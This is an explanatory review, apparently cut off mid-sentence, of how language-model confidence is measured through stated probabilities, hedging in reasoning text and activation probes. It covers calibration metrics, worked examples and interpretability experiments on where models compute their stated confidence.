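# Three readings of a language model's confidence: stated probabilities, reasoning text and internal probes

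## What confidence is and how a measure of it is scored

People increasingly ask large language models, which are programs that generate text, questions whose answers they cannot check on the spot. A model's confidence is anything in its output or internal workings that indicates how much to trust an answer. Researchers read it in three ways. They ask the model to state the probability that its answer is right, they score how doubtful or assured its written reasoning sounds, or they train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate whether the answer is right from numbers the model computes internally. The three readings often disagree about the same answer.

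Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, report an example with all three readings. They asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The correct answer is Glasgow. The model answered York and stated a confidence of 85 out of 100. Its reasoning sounded less sure, as it included the words "I'm not 100% sure" and questioned whether another city had come earlier. The probe put the chance that York was right at 0.665, which was lower than the stated confidence but still above 0.5 for a wrong answer. A user who saw only the stated confidence would have trusted York more than a user who read the reasoning.

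Some machinery lies behind these readings. A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and every layer computes a long vector of numbers for that token. These vectors are the model's activations. From the last layer's vector the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. A reasoning model writes out a stretch of working before its final answer, and that stretch is the reasoning text, also known as chain of thought. A probe takes the activation vector $h$ at one chosen layer and token, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

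$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Xi and colleagues learned the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from 10,000 trivia questions. For each question, they used the activations at the last token before the answer and whether the answer was correct. They did not change the language model.

### Four quantities under one name

Confidence in an answer ordinarily means the chance that the answer is correct. The leading theory of human confidence defines it the same way, though tests on people have given mixed results, according to *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*. Research on language models also uses the word for at least three other things.

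One is commitment, or how settled the model is on its answer. A person can be entirely settled on York. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated commitment from correctness with a design borrowed from experiments on rodents and primates. The model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told what would follow. Later it saw its answer again and chose between submitting it to a user and replying "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. A probe can also measure commitment if it is trained to predict the model's own final answer instead of the correct one. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used such a probe, and classed a piece of reasoning as high-confidence when the probe gave the model's final answer a probability of at least 90% at every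 step. A probe of this kind could give York 0.95 and be accurate even if York is wrong, because it predicts only what the model will answer.

Then there is agreement among repeated samples. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Sampling agreement is the share of $k$ attempts that give the same answer $y$ in substance, whatever the wording:

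$$\text{agreement}(y) = \frac{\text{number of attempts that give } y}{k}$$

If a model answers "York" in seven of ten attempts, York has an agreement of 0.7. Agreement is a useful behavioural measure because it records what the model does and needs neither access to activations nor the model's description of itself. It requires generating $k$ answers instead of one. It is closely related to the probability that the model assigns to an answer's tokens, which is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Sampling draws from that same distribution, but agreement counts different wordings of the same answer together.

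But agreement measures how much a model's outputs vary, which is different from how likely they are to be right. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that the variation comes from random token choice, so treating agreement as the model's degree of belief requires assuming that the two coincide. Much of the literature makes that assumption without mentioning it. Even where it holds, the belief can be wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites Ding's finding that when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model was wrong 48% of the time. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the position of the options, since shuffling them cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29.

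A related measure, semantic entropy, describes how widely the sampled answers vary in meaning. Entropy applies to the whole question, while confidence applies to one particular answer. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) draws this distinction, which many papers ignore. In an example from *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), the entropy for the capital of France depends on the probabilities of Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and every other candidate, while confidence in Paris depends only on the probability of Paris. Like agreement, entropy can't detect a mistake that the model repeats in every sample. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested how well entropy over five samples separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions. Entropy scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while probes scored 0.77 to 0.92. Taking more than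 five samples would make the entropy measure less coarse, but it would not help with misconceptions that the model always repeats.

The last of the four is decisiveness, how sure the wording sounds. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines it as the probability that a reader would assign to a claim based on its wording alone. "It was York" scores higher than "I think it was York", whether or not York is the correct answer. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) score the decisiveness of each step of a reasoning text from 0 to 1. They keep this score separate from any estimate of the model's internal confidence because they want to measure the gap between the two.

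These four quantities do not correspond neatly to the three readings. Decisiveness is by definition a property of the reasoning text. A stated probability is presented as the chance of being right, but it may track commitment instead. The quantity a probe estimates depends on the labels used to train it.

### Confidence before the answer and after it

The timing of the question changes the quantity as well. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two cases as conditional probabilities. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning text, $\hat{y}$ the answer, and $c$ equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

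$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

If a model gets a question right in six attempts out of ten, the correct confidence before each attempt is 0.6, because nothing yet distinguishes the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. Once the model has answered, the ideal confidence is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A method that gives 0.6 every time therefore forecasts success on that question perfectly but can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

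Models' stated confidence is usually slightly more accurate after they answer than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) asked models for their confidence at both points on nine datasets. The largest gain was in mathematics, where the score for how well stated confidence separated right from wrong answers rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 together, with 0.5 being chance. On logic problems, the same two models did slightly better with the confidence they stated beforehand. *Metacognition about the past and future* found a larger difference in people, whose confidence after a task tracked accuracy well but whose confidence before it was no better than chance. Comparing a probe that reads the question with a number the model states after answering therefore mixes a difference in method with a difference in available information.

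### Scoring a measure

The usual scores all need a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and a verdict $c_i$ for each answer, where $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A measure is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this is a property of a set of answers. We can't judge calibration from the 85 for York alone, since a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 15 of every 100 answers that it marks 85. Calibration also depends on which answers are in the set. Matta and colleagues note that a measure with perfect calibration on a whole benchmark must look miscalibrated on the questions the model got wrong, and it can be far off on a single topic.

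Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. It sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the mean confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_m$ in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Zero is best. The result shifts with the choice of bins, which papers seldom justify.

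The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and verdict, and again lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - c_i)^2$$

It is a proper score, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by reporting its true estimate.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half:

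$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

Only the order of the scores counts. Halving every confidence would wreck the calibration and leave AUROC where it was.

AUROC also depends on which pairs of answers are compared. When the pairs come from a whole benchmark, a measure can score well by telling easy questions from hard ones. Xi and colleagues therefore also computed AUROC within questions, comparing only right and wrong answers to the same question. Their probe on Qwen3-14B scored 0.650 within questions, and on every dataset the within-question figure was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the pooled one.

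The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and a formula that Murphy published in 1973 for weather forecasts takes it apart again. In the notation above, with $\bar{c}$ for the overall share of right answers, the version that Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out becomes:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{REL} - \text{RES} + \text{UNC}$$

$$\text{REL} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2, \quad \text{RES} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\text{acc}_m - \bar{c})^2, \quad \text{UNC} = \bar{c}(1 - \bar{c})$$

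Reliability (REL) is squared calibration error, so a high value is bad despite the name. Resolution (RES) measures how much the share of right answers differs between bins, and a high value is good. Uncertainty (UNC) depends only on how often the model is right, not on the measure of confidence. When all answers in a bin have the same confidence, the three terms add up exactly. With few answers, the estimates of reliability and resolution tend to be too high. In Siegert's simulation with 250 forecasts, both were too high by about 0.003 on average, where the true resolution was 0.029.

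### Ten answers worked by hand

Suppose a model gives ten answers and six are right. When asked for its confidence, it states 0.6 for every answer. A probe on the same model assigns 0.9 to each right answer and 0.3 to each wrong one.

The stated confidences all fall in one bin, with mean confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so ECE is 0. Every right answer has the same stated confidence as every wrong answer, so AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24.

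The probe's confidence values fall into two bins. In the upper bin the confidence is 0.9 and the accuracy is 1, a gap of 0.1. In the lower bin the confidence is 0.3 and the accuracy is 0, a gap of 0.3. ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18. AUROC is 1 because every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. The Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.042. The table adds the three Murphy terms and a third measure that reverses the probe's two values, with 0.3 for the right answers and 0.9 for the wrong ones.

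| Measure | ECE | AUROC | Brier | REL | RES | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, always 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Probe, 0.9 right and 0.3 wrong | 0.18 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Probe with its values swapped | 0.78 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The stated confidence has a perfect ECE and the probe has a poor one. Yet someone with time to check four of the ten answers would find every error by checking those the probe scored lowest, whereas the stated confidence would leave them to pick at random. ECE doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only the kind of fault counted under reliability, not resolution. A measure that always gives the model's average accuracy has no such fault, but its resolution is zero. The probe's fault is also easier to fix. Mapping 0.9 to 1 and 0.3 to 0 would bring its ECE to zero, whereas no rescaling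 can make a constant rank anything. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a milder form of this in real models, where stated confidence had a better ECE than sampling agreement but half its resolution.

Resolution can also mislead. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that resolution ignores direction, so the swapped probe has the same resolution as the good one. Good resolution also does not guarantee a good Brier score. In Siegert's example, an event's true chance is equally often 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%, and the forecast is exact except that it turns 55% into 100%. That one overconfident category adds more to the Brier score through the reliability term (0.034) than the whole forecast's resolution subtracts (0.029), so a forecaster who always said 30% would score better.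 Language models also tend to be overconfident, which is a reason to report ECE, AUROC and the Brier score together.

### One quantity or several

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) argues that measures of confidence cannot all estimate a single underlying confidence if they respond to different interventions and disagree on the same transcript. If stated confidence, reasoning text and probe were all noisy estimates of the chance that the answer is right, their disagreements would be random, their average would be more accurate than any one of them, and anything that raised one would tend to raise the others. Tran's argument is that this last condition fails. On Qwen2.5-7B, a single follow-up message from the user lowered the ECE of stated confidence and raised the ECE of the answer's token probability. It left almost unchanged the ECE of a third measure, the probability the model gives to "true"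 when asked whether its answer is true.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Different responses show that at least one reading reflects something besides the chance of being right, but they don't show how much the readings have in common. A thermometer in direct sunlight responds to the sunlight but still measures temperature, though inaccurately.

There may also be no single quantity that all three readings measure. Matta and colleagues compared two-step questions with the second step alone, where the model was given the answer to the first. The second step alone can only be easier than the full question. Yet on 31% of the questions, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking's sampling agreement was higher for the full question, which no coherent set of probabilities allows. Either the model has no coherent degree of belief, or sampling agreement does not reflect the one it has.

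The three readings may be noisy measurements of one quantity, or they may measure different quantities that overlap. If they measure one quantity, the discrepancy between an 85 and a 0.665 is measurement error, and better instruments would remove it. If they measure different quantities, both numbers could be accurate.

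## Stated probabilities: how the number is produced and what it tracks

A stated probability is the most practical of the three readings because it requires only one extra question and works on any model, including commercial ones that expose neither activations nor token probabilities. But a model that writes "85" is generating tokens as it does for any other text, and those tokens may not reflect the chance that its answer is right.

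### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for a number. Kumaran asked models for an integer from 0 (almost no chance of being correct) to 100 (total certainty). He also asked them to choose a label from ten phrases ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt tied each phrase to a tenth of the probability scale, so "Highly likely" (0.8 to 0.9) counts as 0.85. The two formats correlate only moderately, and the better one depends on the model. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 100 in 98.6% of cases on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, so its numbers were almost useless for ranking its answers. Its labels on the same test had an AUROC of 0.64. GPT-4o did slightly better with numbers than with labels on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

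A third format is P(True). Tran asked a model whether its own answer was true and measured the probability it assigned to "true". This format falls between a stated confidence and an internal one, because the researcher reads a token probability instead of the model's written reply.

A bet asks for a decision instead of a description. Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points, and passing scores zero. A model that believes its answer is right with probability $p$, and wants the highest expected score, should answer when

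$$p - (1 - p)L > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

With $L = 3$ the threshold is 0.75. Repeating the offer with different values of $L$ narrows down $p$. An option to pass with no points attached works similarly, except that the model has to guess how bad a wrong answer would be. The wording then matters a lot. In Kumaran's study, GPT-4o passed on 72% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt included an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions had no correct option. Without that warning it passed on 35%, although the answers under review were the same. The rate of passing therefore measures the model's caution as well as its confidence.

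Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers to exam questions, either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. Confidence was higher in the model's own turn, on average by 0.16 with P(True), 0.18 with percentages and 0.27 with labels. They call this an ownership bias. They placed every option of each question in the model's turn, including options the model would not have chosen, so an answer only has to appear in the model's turn to produce the bias.

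### From the first studies to current models

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models contain useful information about which questions they can answer correctly, and Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write out probabilities that correlated well with its accuracy. Several studies found that training models to follow instructions and please human raters makes their token probabilities less well calibrated. Tian and colleagues (2023) reported that these models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was still too high, possibly because models imitate the way people express confidence.

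The finding by Tian and colleagues does not hold everywhere. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, all six instruction-tuned models had a higher calibration error with stated percentages than with token probabilities. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the error was 0.41 with stated percentages and 0.11 with token probabilities. Part of this difference comes from the test design, because the token probabilities of the four options can't add up to more than 1, while a model that rates each option separately can give all four a high percentage.

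A small model's stated confidence can be almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, of which it got 57.2% right. Its AUROC was 0.554, barely above chance.

The best large models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. These included spatial puzzles, exact calculations, questions about a particular word in a well-known book, and practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five of the models did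 worse than that. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also a recent model. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a better baseline for Gemini 3.1 Pro is stating its overall accuracy, 82.7%, as its confidence on every question. That would have scored 0.143, so the confidence it actually stated did distinguish some right answers from wrong ones.

Asking a model for its confidence can also change its answer. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the request made older GPT, Claude and Gemini models less accurate at judging whether a text was faithful to its source. The post-2025 flagship models lost little or no accuracy, and their verdicts matched their stated confidence more closely.

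A model that is well calibrated on one test can be badly calibrated on a harder one. With labels, Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration error of 0.011 on MMLU-Pro, where it got 94% of the questions right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, its accuracy fell to 32% but its confidence fell much less, so its calibration error rose to 0.476.

Open research problems are harder still. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then tried to prove or disprove them. The researchers removed conjectures that had faulty statements or that others or the model had already settled, which left 87. On average, the model gave itself a 61.7% chance of settling each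 of these, and it settled nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% every time.

The model's ranking of the conjectures was more useful than the probabilities themselves. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, though with only nine successes that figure is imprecise. Selecting problems by forecast also made the overconfidence look worse, because if a model's forecasts contain errors, the problems it rates highly will include many that it overrated. This selection would not make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident, since its forecasts would match its success rate on any list chosen by forecast. The model also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, which is a different task from judging a finished answer.

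### When the model computes the number

A model could work out its confidence when asked, by looking back at the question and the answer, or it could assess the answer while processing it, store the result in its activations and retrieve it if asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, call these the just-in-time and cached-retrieval hypotheses. They tested them mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions to choose one of ten confidence labels without reasoning first, and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon. The model then wrote its label.

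The important tokens are the line break after the answer and the final colon. A token's activations depend only on that token and those before it. The request for a confidence label comes after the line break, so an assessment found at the line break can't be a response to that request.

The researchers began with steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to see how its output changes. They averaged the line-break activations for 25 answers that the model had labelled "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 labelled "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply encode whether an answer was correct. Stated confidence rose when they added the vector at the line break and fell when they subtracted it, with the strongest effects at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just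 after the line break had no effect. The effect at the line break suggests that the model does not compute its confidence only at the colon.

The next two experiments tested whether the line break is sufficient and necessary for the stated confidence. In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average from other answers, which lowered the stated confidence to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token recovered none. In the noising experiment, they left the answer intact and replaced the line-break activations with an average over confident and unconfident cases. This disrupted only some of the reports, so the line break contributes to the stated confidence but is not its only source.

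Both results would also be possible if the line break only stored the content of the answer and the model judged it at later tokens. The swap experiment tested this by moving line-break activations from one question to another. When a high-confidence answer received the activations of a low-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, and the opposite swap raised it, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Swaps between answers of similar confidence produced only the general disturbance that any foreign activations cause. The swaps therefore transferred a level of confidence, not just the content of another answer.

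Finally, the researchers blocked attention, the operation through which a token draws on earlier ones. Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the reports, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. The full prompt has more than a hundred tokens of instructions through which information could travel, so the researchers shortened it to find out where the colon gets its information. In the short version, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of reports. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers. This suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

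Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model does not compute its confidence just in time. Their evidence rules out the simplest version of that hypothesis, in which the model computes its confidence entirely at the final colon, but the model may still do some computation after the request. In the full prompt, preventing all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of the reports. When only the line break could attend to it, 40% still changed. Many reports therefore depend on other tokens that attend to the answer, and some of those tokens come after the request. The researchers describe stored confidence as the dominant route, not the only one.

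Another limit is that the model was reading an earlier answer in a new prompt, which began with a statement that the answer was its own. The experiments show that an assessment exists once the model has read the answer and before anyone asks for it. The same assessment plausibly forms while the model first writes the answer, since both cases use the same machinery, but this is an inference because the prompts were different.

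The pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering had a weaker effect there. In Magistral Small 24B, a reasoning model from Mistral, patching and swapping at the line break worked, but noising it had no effect. Probes showed that information about the coming confidence report built up along the reasoning text and peaked at its last token. The colon could probably draw on this second copy when the one at the line break was missing.

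### First-order and second-order confidence

Research on human and animal decisions offers two accounts of where a confidence report comes from. In a first-order account, the signal that selected the answer also sets the confidence. For a language model, stated confidence would then be a readout of the answer's token probabilities. In a second-order account, a separate computation evaluates the choice, using partly different information. That additional information, which a purely first-order system lacks, allows a second-order system to choose an answer and then detect that it is probably wrong.

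To compare the accounts, Kumaran and colleagues predicted Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence from six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities: their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last token. Together these explained 10% of the variance in the reports. The researchers then added the line-break activations and measured the improvement:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{tokens}} = 0.38$$

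The activations explained a further 38% of the variance at the best layer. The remaining 52% may not be noise, because the figure depends on how the regression is set up. With a different setup, the line break alone explained about 75%. The reports are also not fully repeatable. When the model rated the same answers under two prompts, one set of ratings explained 40% of the variance in the other.

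Steering, patching and noising the activations at the token just before the answer did not change the model's stated confidence, even though those activations produce the answer's first token. This is a second piece of evidence that the confidence is not a readout of the signals that chose the answer.

This is good evidence that stated confidence is not a plain readout of token probabilities, but a second-order account needs more evidence. The six summaries cover only the tokens the model wrote and leave out the probabilities of rival answers, which a first-order signal could include. The extra information also doesn't make the report more accurate. The mean log-probability ranked Gemma's right answers above its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. So some of the information the line break adds must be about something other than whether the answer is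 right.

### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran's commit-or-abstain study proposes what that might be. For each model and test, he measured how well stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right, and how well it predicted whether the model would later submit the answer or abstain. The difference between the two AUROCs is the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{choice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

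For comparison, he did the same with the token probability of the chosen option, after rescaling it on separate questions. The table gives the results on SimpleQA for four models answering without reasoning text.

| Model | Label: correctness | Label: choice | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
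| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

Across these models on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, the median gap was 0.13 for labels and 0.02 for token probabilities. Token probabilities predicted correctness better than labels did for all four models, although for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA they also predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness.

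A gap between how well confidence predicts a model's choices and how well it predicts correctness is weak evidence by itself, because a perfectly calibrated model can show one. If such a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.7, its confidence predicts its choices with an AUROC of 1 but predicts correctness less well, because some answers given 0.9 are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed from each model's stated confidence the part that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the later choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but had no consistent relation to correctness (median 0.49). He concludes that stated confidence contains a component tied to commitment and independent of the evidence for the answer.

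The test shows that stated confidence and later choices share something unrelated to correctness, but it doesn't establish whether that is a separate readiness to commit or a persistent mistake about the chance of being right. Suppose stated confidence is the model's imperfect estimate of being right, and the model also uses that estimate to decide whether to submit. Once the accurate part of the estimate is removed, the remaining errors are unrelated to correctness but still predict the choice, because the model acted on them. Similarly, a person who wrongly believes the answer is York will both claim to be sure and bet on it. Kumaran allows for part of this when he notes that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence.

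The activations add some support for the commitment reading. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the token after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen the option to abstain. A probe for correctness at the same token reached at most about 0.66. Activations also fell into two clusters along the choice probe's direction, close in size to the shares of answers that the model later submitted and withheld. That looks more like a yes-or-no decision than a graded probability, although a probe trained to separate two choices will tend to produce such clusters. For causal evidence, Kumaran took the direction associated with stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token probability. Steering the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction during the later choice made it abstain more often.

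He repeated the behavioural tests with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-OSS-120B. Stated confidence predicted the model's later choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, all but Kimi K2 Think on Humanity's Last Exam. The median gap was 0.16. In an analysis of variance, the later choice accounted for more of the variation in stated confidence than correctness did in 13 of the 16. The medians were 0.14 for the choice and 0.05 for correctness.

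Kumaran cautions that the comparison with token probability is much less informative for these models. By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, its reasoning text has often already reached one, so the answer's token probability is close to 1 and reflects little of the earlier uncertainty. He could make the comparison for only seven of the 16 combinations, and in four of those stated confidence predicted correctness better. The models also had their reasoning text in context both when they stated their confidence and when they made their choice, so a persuasive but mistaken argument in that text could have raised their confidence and influenced their choice.

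How useful an 85 is to a reader depends on how well the model's stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones on similar questions. Rescaling can help when forecasts are in roughly the right order but too high, as with the conjectures. It can't help with Gemma 4's labels on SimpleQA, because a high label there was a fair sign that the model would stand by its answer but told readers almost nothing about whether the answer was right.

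## Uncertainty in the reasoning text: how it is scored and what it tracks

Before stating its confidence, a reasoning model often writes thousands of tokens in which it raises doubts, checks steps and changes its answer. With only a rule for turning words into a score, a reader can estimate the model's confidence from this text, without asking the model anything further or having access to its activations.

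### Counting words and judging steps

The simplest scoring rule counts words that express doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses nine: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might" and "check". In mathematical reasoning by four Qwen and DeepSeek models, "wait" was by far the most common. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) has a longer list that includes "approximately", "often" and "typically". A longer list detects more expressions of doubt, but it also flags sentences that express no doubt, such as "adults typically have 32 teeth".

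Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, weigh doubt against checking. They count the hedges $h$ in a reasoning text $T$ and the words $v$ that announce a check, such as "verify", and compute a hedge-to-verify ratio:

$$\text{HVR}(T) = \frac{h(T)}{v(T) + 1}$$

A high ratio means the reasoning text expresses doubts and does little to resolve them. Models use different words to hedge, so Pandey and colleagues build a separate word list for each model from 90 of its reasoning texts. Word lists would be unnecessary if a model learned to write an explicit marker at uncertain points, as in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026).

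The alternative to counting is to have a judge model rate how sure each step sounds. Gani and colleagues, at Yale, split the reasoning text at blank lines and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the decisiveness of each step. In their prompt's scored examples, "The answer is 100" gets 1.0, a claim with "probably" gets 0.689, and a question to the reader gets 0.011. The judge's scores correlated well with human ratings on short factual answers (0.88) but less well on longer passages (0.63). Reasoning steps are often fragments or self-directed questions, so the correlation for them could differ from both figures.

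Two invented steps about the European City of Culture question show how the methods differ. The decisiveness scores are what a judge might give. The ratio is based on an assumed word list that counts "maybe" as a hedge and "check" as a verifying word.

| Invented step | Count of the nine words | Hedge-to-verify ratio | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "York held the title in 1990, so the answer is York." | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
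| "Wait, maybe another city came earlier. Let me check the dates." | 3 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The word "check" raises the count in the first method and lowers the ratio in the second. Whether checking signals doubt or resolves it depends on the result of the check, which neither method takes into account.

### What "wait" signals

Reconsiderations are harder to interpret than hedges because a model may write "wait" out of habit. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the habit through 120 models and training checkpoints and found that it comes mostly from training data. Of 14 models whose base model did not use the word, 13 used it after training on other models' reasoning texts. Reinforcement learning alone almost never produced it, even when it greatly raised accuracy. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 91.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems,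 but wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. The absence of the word is therefore weak evidence of how hard a problem was for a model.

To test whether "wait" and similar words signal anything, Kou and colleagues took a run of correct steps and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They let the model continue both and recorded whether it wrote such a word within two sentences. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate training stages, reinforcement learning made these words better at distinguishing the faulty version from the correct one, but it also made the model use them more often when nothing was wrong. The words carry information about errors, but the number of errors implied by a given count changes with training, so it is unsafe to compare counts between models or between two versions of one model.

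A marker's position in the text also matters. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after the model had settled on its answer. Using a judge model may not improve the scoring, since Kou and colleagues found that automated judges of revisions could reverse trends seen in human labels.

### The Yale study of wording and internal confidence

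Gani and colleagues asked whether a model sounds as sure as it is internally. For a step $s_i$ with decisiveness $D(s_i)$ and internal confidence $C(s_i)$, both between 0 and 1, they define faithfulness as

$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|$$

If internal confidence were 0.8 at both invented steps above, the first would score 1 − |0.95 − 0.8| = 0.85 and the second 1 − |0.20 − 0.8| = 0.40, for an average of 0.625. The formula does not include correctness, so a false step scores 1 if the confidence expressed in the text equals the internal confidence.

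Most texts have similar internal confidence and would dominate the score for a whole dataset if it were a plain average. To prevent this, Gani and colleagues sort the texts by internal confidence, divide them into groups of equal size, and weight each group by the range of confidence it covers.

They estimated internal confidence in three ways:

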